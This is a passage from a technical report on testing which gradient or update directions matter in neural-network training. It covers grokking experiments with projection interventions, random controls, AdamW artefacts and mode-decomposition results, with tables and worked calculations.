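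In a later comparison on the same passages, the five directions with the largest effects on the outputs reproduced 73% of the variation, while the five with the most movement in the weights reproduced 13%. Choosing directions by the size of the update can therefore miss those that most affect a language model's outputs. The paper doesn't cover which kinds of text each direction affects. Researchers could use its split between validation and test passages to study this, choosing a description for each direction on one set and checking it on the other.

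## Testing a chosen basis against the behaviour to be explained

Gradients, parameter updates, weights and activations will each yield a few leading directions, and a researcher can usually find something that those directions seem to explain. To test the explanation, the researcher has to decide beforehand what would count as failure, then alter the directions and see whether the behaviour changes.

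### A procedure in six steps

1. Name the behaviour, and measure it with something that doesn't share derivatives with the basis. Xu's coupling ratio breaks this rule for gradients. At step 0 of an addition run, before the network had learned anything, the current gradient already had a ratio of 20. (Xu squares the changes, so the centroids moved about 4.5 times as far as along a random direction.) The number of steps until a network answers unseen questions is a safer measure. A check of the mechanism is another. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, kept only the five strongest frequencies in the outputs of networks trained on modular addition, and accuracy stayed above 99%.

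2. Put the null model through the same sums, windows and scaling as the data. Random steps give a large first component once someone adds them up, so a baseline for single steps is no use for judging a displacement.

3. Estimate the directions twice, then test them on data that played no part in choosing them. *No Subspace to Track* (2026) studied GaLore, a training method that saves memory by working in a small gradient subspace and recomputing it at intervals. The subspace seemed to turn almost completely each time. But two estimates made at the same step disagreed just as much, and only about 39 of 128 directions were reproducible. The pattern held in language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Across random seeds, a researcher can repeat the recipe for finding directions but can't reuse the directions, because each network arranges its neurons differently.

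4. Change one ingredient at a time. Yildirim fixed the attention pattern in some networks and the length of the activations in others, and either change removed the delay before generalisation on modular addition. Neither sped up learning when the task was to combine permutations, where order matters. Without that second task, both changes might have looked like general improvements to training.

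5. Train while keeping only the chosen directions, and again while removing them. Keeping shows whether they are enough, and removing shows whether the network needs them. This is how Song and colleagues discovered that the steepest directions contribute little to learning. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) repeated the test on several copies of a network that train separately and regularly average their weights. Again, the component outside the steep directions sustained training. Varying the number of directions, as Belrose and Scherlis did, makes the test more informative still.

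6. Match the random controls in size as well as rank. Three random directions hold almost none of a long vector, so removing them is hardly an intervention. This is also why the damage from deleting leading update directions from finished weights is so hard to interpret.

### Keeping or removing three directions

Xu applied the fifth step to the networks that had shown the high coupling ratios. The interventions changed only the training of the 131,072 attention weights. The embeddings, feed-forward layers and output layer trained as usual.

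Let $P$ be the projection onto the three leading directions at the current stage of training. Keeping those directions replaces a vector $x$ with $Px$, and removing them replaces it with $x - Px$. As a control, Xu did the same with three random directions, drawing new ones at every step. In one version of the experiment, $x$ was the finished AdamW update. The table gives the number of steps until accuracy on unseen questions reached 98%.

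| Update projected | Addition, three seeds | Mean | Speed-up | Multiplication, three seeds | Mean | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3,550; 3,450; 3,025 | 3,342 | | 3,100; 3,500; 3,025 | 3,208 | |
| Remove chosen three | 2,925; 2,625; 2,725 | 2,758 | 1.21 | 2,350; 3,200; 3,275 | 2,942 | 1.09 |
| Keep chosen three | 1,600; 1,875; 1,575 | 1,683 | 1.99 | 1,500; 1,725; 1,850 | 1,692 | 1.90 |
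| Remove random three | 3,600; 3,525; 3,125 | 3,417 | 0.98 | 3,075; 3,500; 3,050 | 3,208 | 1.00 |
| Keep random three | 1,500; 1,450; 1,450 | 1,467 | 2.28 | 1,275; 1,625; 1,800 | 1,567 | 2.05 |

In the other version, Xu projected the gradient and then let AdamW compute its averages from what remained. These results are for addition only.

| Gradient projected | Addition, three seeds | Mean | Speed-up |
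|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3,550; 3,525; 3,000 | 3,358 | |
| Remove chosen three | 3,525; 3,425; 2,950 | 3,300 | 1.02 |
| Keep chosen three | 1,425; 1,675; 1,475 | 1,525 | 2.20 |
| Remove random three | 3,575; 3,450; 3,050 | 3,358 | 1.00 |
| Keep random three | 1,425; 1,475; 1,375 | 1,425 | 2.36 |

Removing the chosen directions never prevented grokking, so grokking doesn't require them in the sense this experiment tests. Keeping only three directions made the network grok about twice as fast, but random directions worked at least as well as the chosen ones. A high coupling ratio therefore didn't identify directions that were special for learning the task.

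The random directions were faster than the chosen ones in all six comparisons with the update projected, by 50 to 425 steps, and in two of the three with the gradient projected; the third was a tie. Xu calls the chosen and random directions statistically indistinguishable, and some of these gaps are probably noise, since ordinary runs with the same seed differ by up to 75 steps between the two tables. Still, the consistency of the gaps suggests that the chosen directions were slightly worse.

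Xu concludes that the speed-up depends on the rank of the restriction and not on its direction, and that most of AdamW's ordinary movement in the attention weights does not contribute to grokking. Xu limits this claim to the settings tested and leaves the cause of the speed-up for later work to explain.

### How little three random directions keep

All the restricted runs used three directions, so they can't show that a low rank causes the speed-up. The calculations below are original and suggest another explanation. They start from a rule that Xu gave in the February paper on grokking: $K$ random directions in $P$ dimensions hold about $\sqrt{K/P}$ of a vector's length. Here that is

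$$\sqrt{3/131{,}072} = 0.0048,$$

or about 0.5%.

Suppose every attention weight moves by the full learning rate of 0.001. The update then has a length of $0.001 \times \sqrt{131{,}072} = 0.36$, and projection onto three random directions cuts it to 0.0017. Because the directions change at every step, the shortened updates are nearly perpendicular to one another. Over the 1,467 steps that the addition networks took to grok, they add up to only

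$$0.0017 \times \sqrt{1{,}467} \approx 0.07.$$

That is a fifth of the length of one full-sized ordinary update. These networks grokked with their attention weights practically frozen.

Projecting the gradient first, by contrast, leaves the attention weights moving in steps of roughly ordinary size, because AdamW divides by the size of recent gradients, which cancels the shrinkage. But the direction of the projected gradient is almost entirely random, and its cosine with the real gradient is only 0.0048. Even if the real gradient pointed the same way throughout training, the cosine between it and the total movement after 1,425 steps would be only about $0.0048 \times \sqrt{1{,}425} = 0.18$.

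The updates also don't stay within the three directions. Momentum averages the latest projected gradient with earlier ones, which lay along other random directions. In the long run, the latest gradient supplies only $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$ of the average's squared length, and rescaling each parameter changes the direction further. Each of the 1,425 steps uses three new random directions, for a total of 4,275. The total change in the attention weights can therefore have thousands of dimensions, even though Xu describes the restriction as rank 3.

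In both random conditions, attention also learns almost nothing from the loss. Perhaps the network groks sooner because attention can no longer help it memorise particular pairs of numbers. That would also fit the slightly slower grokking with the chosen directions, which presumably let more information through.

One objection to this explanation is that those runs still grokked about twice as fast, even though attention would have learned almost normally in them if the chosen directions held most of the attention gradient. The share of the gradient in those directions, $\lVert Pg\rVert/\lVert g\rVert$, is easy to compute and would help to settle the question, but Xu doesn't report it. The share may be small, because the directions come from a window of 20 checkpoints and gradient directions can change quickly.

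The decisive control is a run with the attention weights frozen at their starting values. If the network grokked after about 1,450 steps, the restriction to three directions would be irrelevant. If it took about 3,350 steps, as in ordinary training, the small or random movements in Xu's runs must have helped. If it never grokked, grokking would require at least some movement in the attention weights.

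A few further runs would separate rank from size:

- three random directions that Xu draws once and keeps, so that the total change really does have three dimensions
- three random directions with the projected update stretched back to its original length
- 30, 300 and 3,000 random directions, which hold about 1.5%, 5% and 15% of an update's length.

Weight decay on the attention weights probably doesn't cause the speed-up. The speed-up is similar whether the projection is applied to the finished update, which removes nearly all of that decay, or only to the gradient, which leaves it in place. When Xu switched off weight decay everywhere for one seed, neither the ordinary run nor the runs that kept three directions grokked within 8,000 steps. Since the networks with nearly frozen attention did grok when decay was on, decay on the other weights seems to be enough for grokking.

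### Networks in which attention can't learn

Yildirim's experiment is close to the missing control. Attention normally computes a score for each pair of positions and uses the scores to set how much each position contributes. Yildirim set all the scores to zero, so every position contributed equally. Training could still change the matrices that determine what each position contributes.

Networks with ordinary attention, trained on addition modulo 113, took an average of 54,160 passes through the data to generalise at a low learning rate and 7,800 at a higher one. With equal attention, all ten networks of the standard design reached 100% accuracy on unseen questions within 20,000 passes. In the plotted run, accuracy on training and unseen questions rose together from the start. This supports the idea that learning where to attend can delay grokking, though equal attention still leaves half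 of the attention weights free to train.

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze much more, leaving all the internal layers of a two-layer transformer, including attention, at their random starting values. They trained only the embeddings and the output layer. On addition modulo 199, a network 1,024 units wide reached a median accuracy of 100% on unseen questions across ten runs. The learned embeddings formed circles, as they do in fully trained networks. A network can therefore learn modular addition without changing its attention weights, so it is unsurprising that three arbitrary directions are enough.

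But width matters. A frozen network 16 units wide reached only 1.3%, compared with 97.2% for a fully trained one. Xu's networks are 128 units wide and also have trained feed-forward layers, so we can't tell from either result how fast they would grok with frozen attention.

*Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) seems at first to suggest the opposite. In its account, a transformer generalises only once its attention concentrates on the informative positions. Generalisation is delayed mainly because the feed-forward layers memorise the training answers first, which weakens the gradient that trains attention. If so, preventing attention from learning should hinder generalisation further.

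But the inputs to Xu's networks are just the two numbers to be added or multiplied. Both positions are informative, so equal attention is already a good pattern, and there is little for attention to learn. The two accounts could both be right. Freezing attention in a bad pattern would test this. Xu's network reads its answer from the first position, so if that position attended only to itself, the network couldn't use the second number to solve the task, and this should prevent grokking. Freezing equal attention should speed up grokking.

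### The same test on a whole network

In February, Xu had tried a similar restriction on all of the network's roughly 290,000 parameters. The 16 directions were principal components of the changes in the attention weights. After step 500, when the networks had memorised their training questions, Xu changed the gradient to

$$Pg + (1-s)(g - Pg),$$

where $s$ sets the strength. At full strength, $s = 1$, only the 16 directions remain, and none of the 12 runs grokked. Random directions also prevented grokking. At $s = 0.75$, the principal components delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps, while random directions changed its timing by less than 50 steps at all the intermediate strengths.

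Xu's random control was hardly an intervention. Sixteen random directions hold $\sqrt{16/290{,}000} = 0.7\%$ of the gradient's length, so at $s = 0.75$ the formula multiplies nearly the whole gradient by 0.25. AdamW ignores a constant factor in the gradient, so apart from a brief adjustment, training should continue as before. The difference at intermediate strengths is therefore weaker evidence than Xu suggests for the claim that grokking requires specific learned directions.

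The experiment also keeps the learned directions and weakens everything else. It can show that those directions aren't enough, but showing that the network needs them would require removing them. At intermediate strengths, the weakening mainly tilts the attention gradient further towards the learned directions, and this slowed grokking.

The failures at full strength also have a simple explanation. All 16 principal components lie in the attention weights, so the embeddings, feed-forward layers and output layer receive no gradient. If AdamW still applies its weight decay of 1, they shrink by 0.1% per step, and a network can't be expected to learn when only $e^{-3} \approx 5\%$ of their values remains after 3,000 steps.

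The April networks grokked with only three directions because the restriction did not apply to most of the network. Both sets of results fit the view that learning in the other layers matters more for modular addition than learning in attention. Neither is evidence that low rank helps in general.

### Projecting before or after AdamW

Removing the chosen directions had only one apparent effect in April, which was to speed up grokking on addition by a factor of 1.21. This happened when Xu projected them out of the finished update, but not out of the gradient. Xu regards the gradient version as cleaner and the speed-up as an artefact. In the update version, AdamW's running averages still contain the full gradient, so information about the removed directions can leak into later steps.

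The gradient version has a problem of its own, because AdamW can move the weights along a direction even when the gradient has no component along it. For an original example, take a gradient of $(4, 1, 1)$ and remove the direction $v = (1, 1, 1)/\sqrt3$:

$$(4,1,1) - (2,2,2) = (2,-1,-1).$$

Removing the gradient's component along $v$ leaves a vector perpendicular to $v$. However, Adam's first step depends only on the signs of that vector's entries, and with a learning rate of 0.001 it is $(-0.001, 0.001, 0.001)$. This step has 11% of its squared length along $v$, and it moves the weights along $v$ in the direction that raises the loss. Gradient descent with the original gradient would have moved them the other way. Weight decay also moves the weights along $v$.

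The speed-up could therefore have vanished because the gradient version never fully removed the directions. The evidence for the speed-up is also weak. On multiplication, where it averaged 1.09, one of the three seeds was slower with the directions removed.

| | Projecting the gradient | Projecting the update |
|---|---|---|
| What AdamW's averages contain | Only the part of the gradient that remains | The full gradient |
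| Whether the weights can move along removed directions | Yes, through rescaling and weight decay | No, while those directions are in the basis |
| What happens to weight decay | It continues in full | The projection applies to it too |

A stricter test would project both the gradient and the finished update, to block both the leak through AdamW's averages and the movement that rescaling creates. Projecting the update would still remove the weight decay along those directions, so the control should lose the same amount of decay. Under plain gradient descent with no momentum or weight decay, projecting the gradient and projecting the update are the same operation.

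### Whether the updates add up to the change in output

*Mode Dynamics* tests a basis by asking whether movements along its directions add up to the observed change in a network's outputs. It applies singular value decomposition to all the updates between saved checkpoints and calls the resulting directions modes. If $u_k$ is a mode, $a_{k,t}$ is the distance that update $t$ moves along it, and $J(\theta_t)$ contains the slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights, then

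$$f(\theta_T) - f(\theta_0) \approx \sum_t \sum_k a_{k,t}\, J(\theta_t)\, u_k .$$

The two-weight network from the start of the report gives a simple example, with the two weights as the directions. At $w = 0.5$ and $v = 3$, with an input of 2, the output's slope is 6 for $w$ and 1 for $v$. Based on these slopes, the first update, $(-0.12, -0.02)$, should change the output by $-0.72$ through $w$ and $-0.02$ through $v$, for a total of $-0.74$. The actual change was $-0.735$.

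With all the modes and small enough steps, the sum has to match the observed change, so the useful test is how few modes are enough. In 15 small networks that learned a sine curve, ten modes reproduced an average of 99.8% of the variation in the change after 20,000 passes through the data. Random directions did poorly. Slopes from the start of training also did poorly, and did worse as training went on, because the effect of moving along a mode depends on the current weights.

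The paper also tested image networks with 730,087 parameters, which learned to compress and reconstruct small photographs. Fifty modes reproduced 91% of the variation in the change on unseen images, although they held only 44% of the squared movement. Shuffling the weights within each tensor and flipping some of their signs kept the size of every movement, but the score fell to −0.91, which is worse than predicting the average change everywhere. The match therefore depends on the particular combinations of weights that move together, not just on the amount of movement in each layer.

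In Pythia-70M, the five modes with the largest effects on the output reproduced far more of the output change than the five that moved the weights most. On two other measures, the five that moved the weights most did better.

| Measure on 128 unseen passages | Five with the largest output effect | Five with the most movement |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in output change reproduced | 72.8% | 13.4% |
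| KL divergence from the trained model | 58.3 | 22.1 |
| Same next word as the trained model | 0% | 8.6% |

Choosing modes by their effect does worse on the last two measures, although both sets predict words badly. With 20 modes, however, choosing by effect gave the lower KL divergence. A researcher who tests against "the model's behaviour" therefore has to say whether that means all the scores, the probabilities or the chosen word.

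Finer calculations and twice as many intervals between checkpoints improved the results, but 80 of the 100 modes still recovered the trained model's next word in 64% of passages, compared with 97% for the complete updates. The 20 omitted modes had little effect on most scores but changed many predictions.

### Removing modes with matched controls

Showing that the modes' contributions add up doesn't show that learning depends on particular modes, so *Mode Dynamics* also removed some modes during training. The network had one layer and 13,472 parameters. Each input contained a token followed by a target and ended by repeating the first token, and the network had to answer with the target. It was trained on 864 of the 1,080 possible inputs and tested on the other 216.

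The paper took the modes from an ordinary run and ranked them by their effect on the outputs for the training inputs. It then started a new run from the same weights and projected the gradient away from the top modes at every step. Training used plain gradient descent on all the examples instead of AdamW, which could have reintroduced movement along those modes.

One control removed other modes that had moved the weights by similar amounts but affected the outputs less. The other shuffled the top modes within each tensor before removing them. The table gives average accuracy on the test inputs after 7,000 steps, for five seeds.

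| Directions removed | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top modes by output effect | 29.8% | 21.5% | 38.6% |
| Modes with similar movement | 89.1% | 86.1% | 87.0% |
| Shuffled top modes | 95.7% | 96.0% | 95.8% |

Ordinary training reached 95.7%. Guessing at random among the five tokens other than the repeated one would give 20%, so removing three top modes left the network close to guessing. After 10,000 steps, the networks without their top modes were still at 35–48%, compared with 99% for ordinary training.

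The shuffled control is weak because a shuffled mode is close to a random direction (see the sixth step), and one random direction holds about $1/\sqrt{13{,}472} = 0.9\%$ of the gradient's length. Removing it should therefore make no difference, and the experiments found none. The modes with similar movement are a more demanding comparison, and the large gap between them and the top modes is the best evidence in these experiments that particular update directions matter for learning. But if the most influential mode also moved the weights most, no other mode could fully match its movement, so the sizes of the matched movements would be worth publishing.

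The top modes also came from a run that had already solved the task. Removing them prevents the network from learning the task the way that run did, and it may have needed more time to find another way. Removing five modes did less damage than removing three, so the damage doesn't always increase with the number removed.

These results look very different from Xu's, where removing three directions had no effect. The two experiments differ in the optimizer, the task, the part of the network and the way the directions were found. The most important difference may be that *Mode Dynamics* blocked the same directions throughout training, while Xu's basis changed during training. As soon as a direction left Xu's basis, the network could move along it again. Repeating Xu's test with directions fixed in advance would show whether this explains the different results.

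### Which measurement answers which question

Much of the disagreement between gradients and updates comes from using one to answer a question about the other. For each of three common questions, the table lists the quantity to record and the test that could prove an answer wrong. *Mode Dynamics* connects the last two rows by multiplying an update by the gradients of the model's outputs with respect to its weights, which shows how the update changed those outputs.

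| Question | What to record | Decisive test |
|---|---|---|
| What drives the loss now? | The gradient at the current checkpoint, separately for each task or example | Train along only the chosen directions, then along everything else, and compare the loss on fresh data |
| What did the optimizer do? | Updates and displacement, with the gradient and weight-decay parts logged separately | Compare with the same optimizer, schedule and decay on random gradients, then add momentum, rescaling and decay one at a time |
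| What does the model compute? | Activations and outputs, together with the weights that produce them | Change or delete the proposed mechanism and measure a named behaviour on new inputs, with a random control that changes the model by the same amount |
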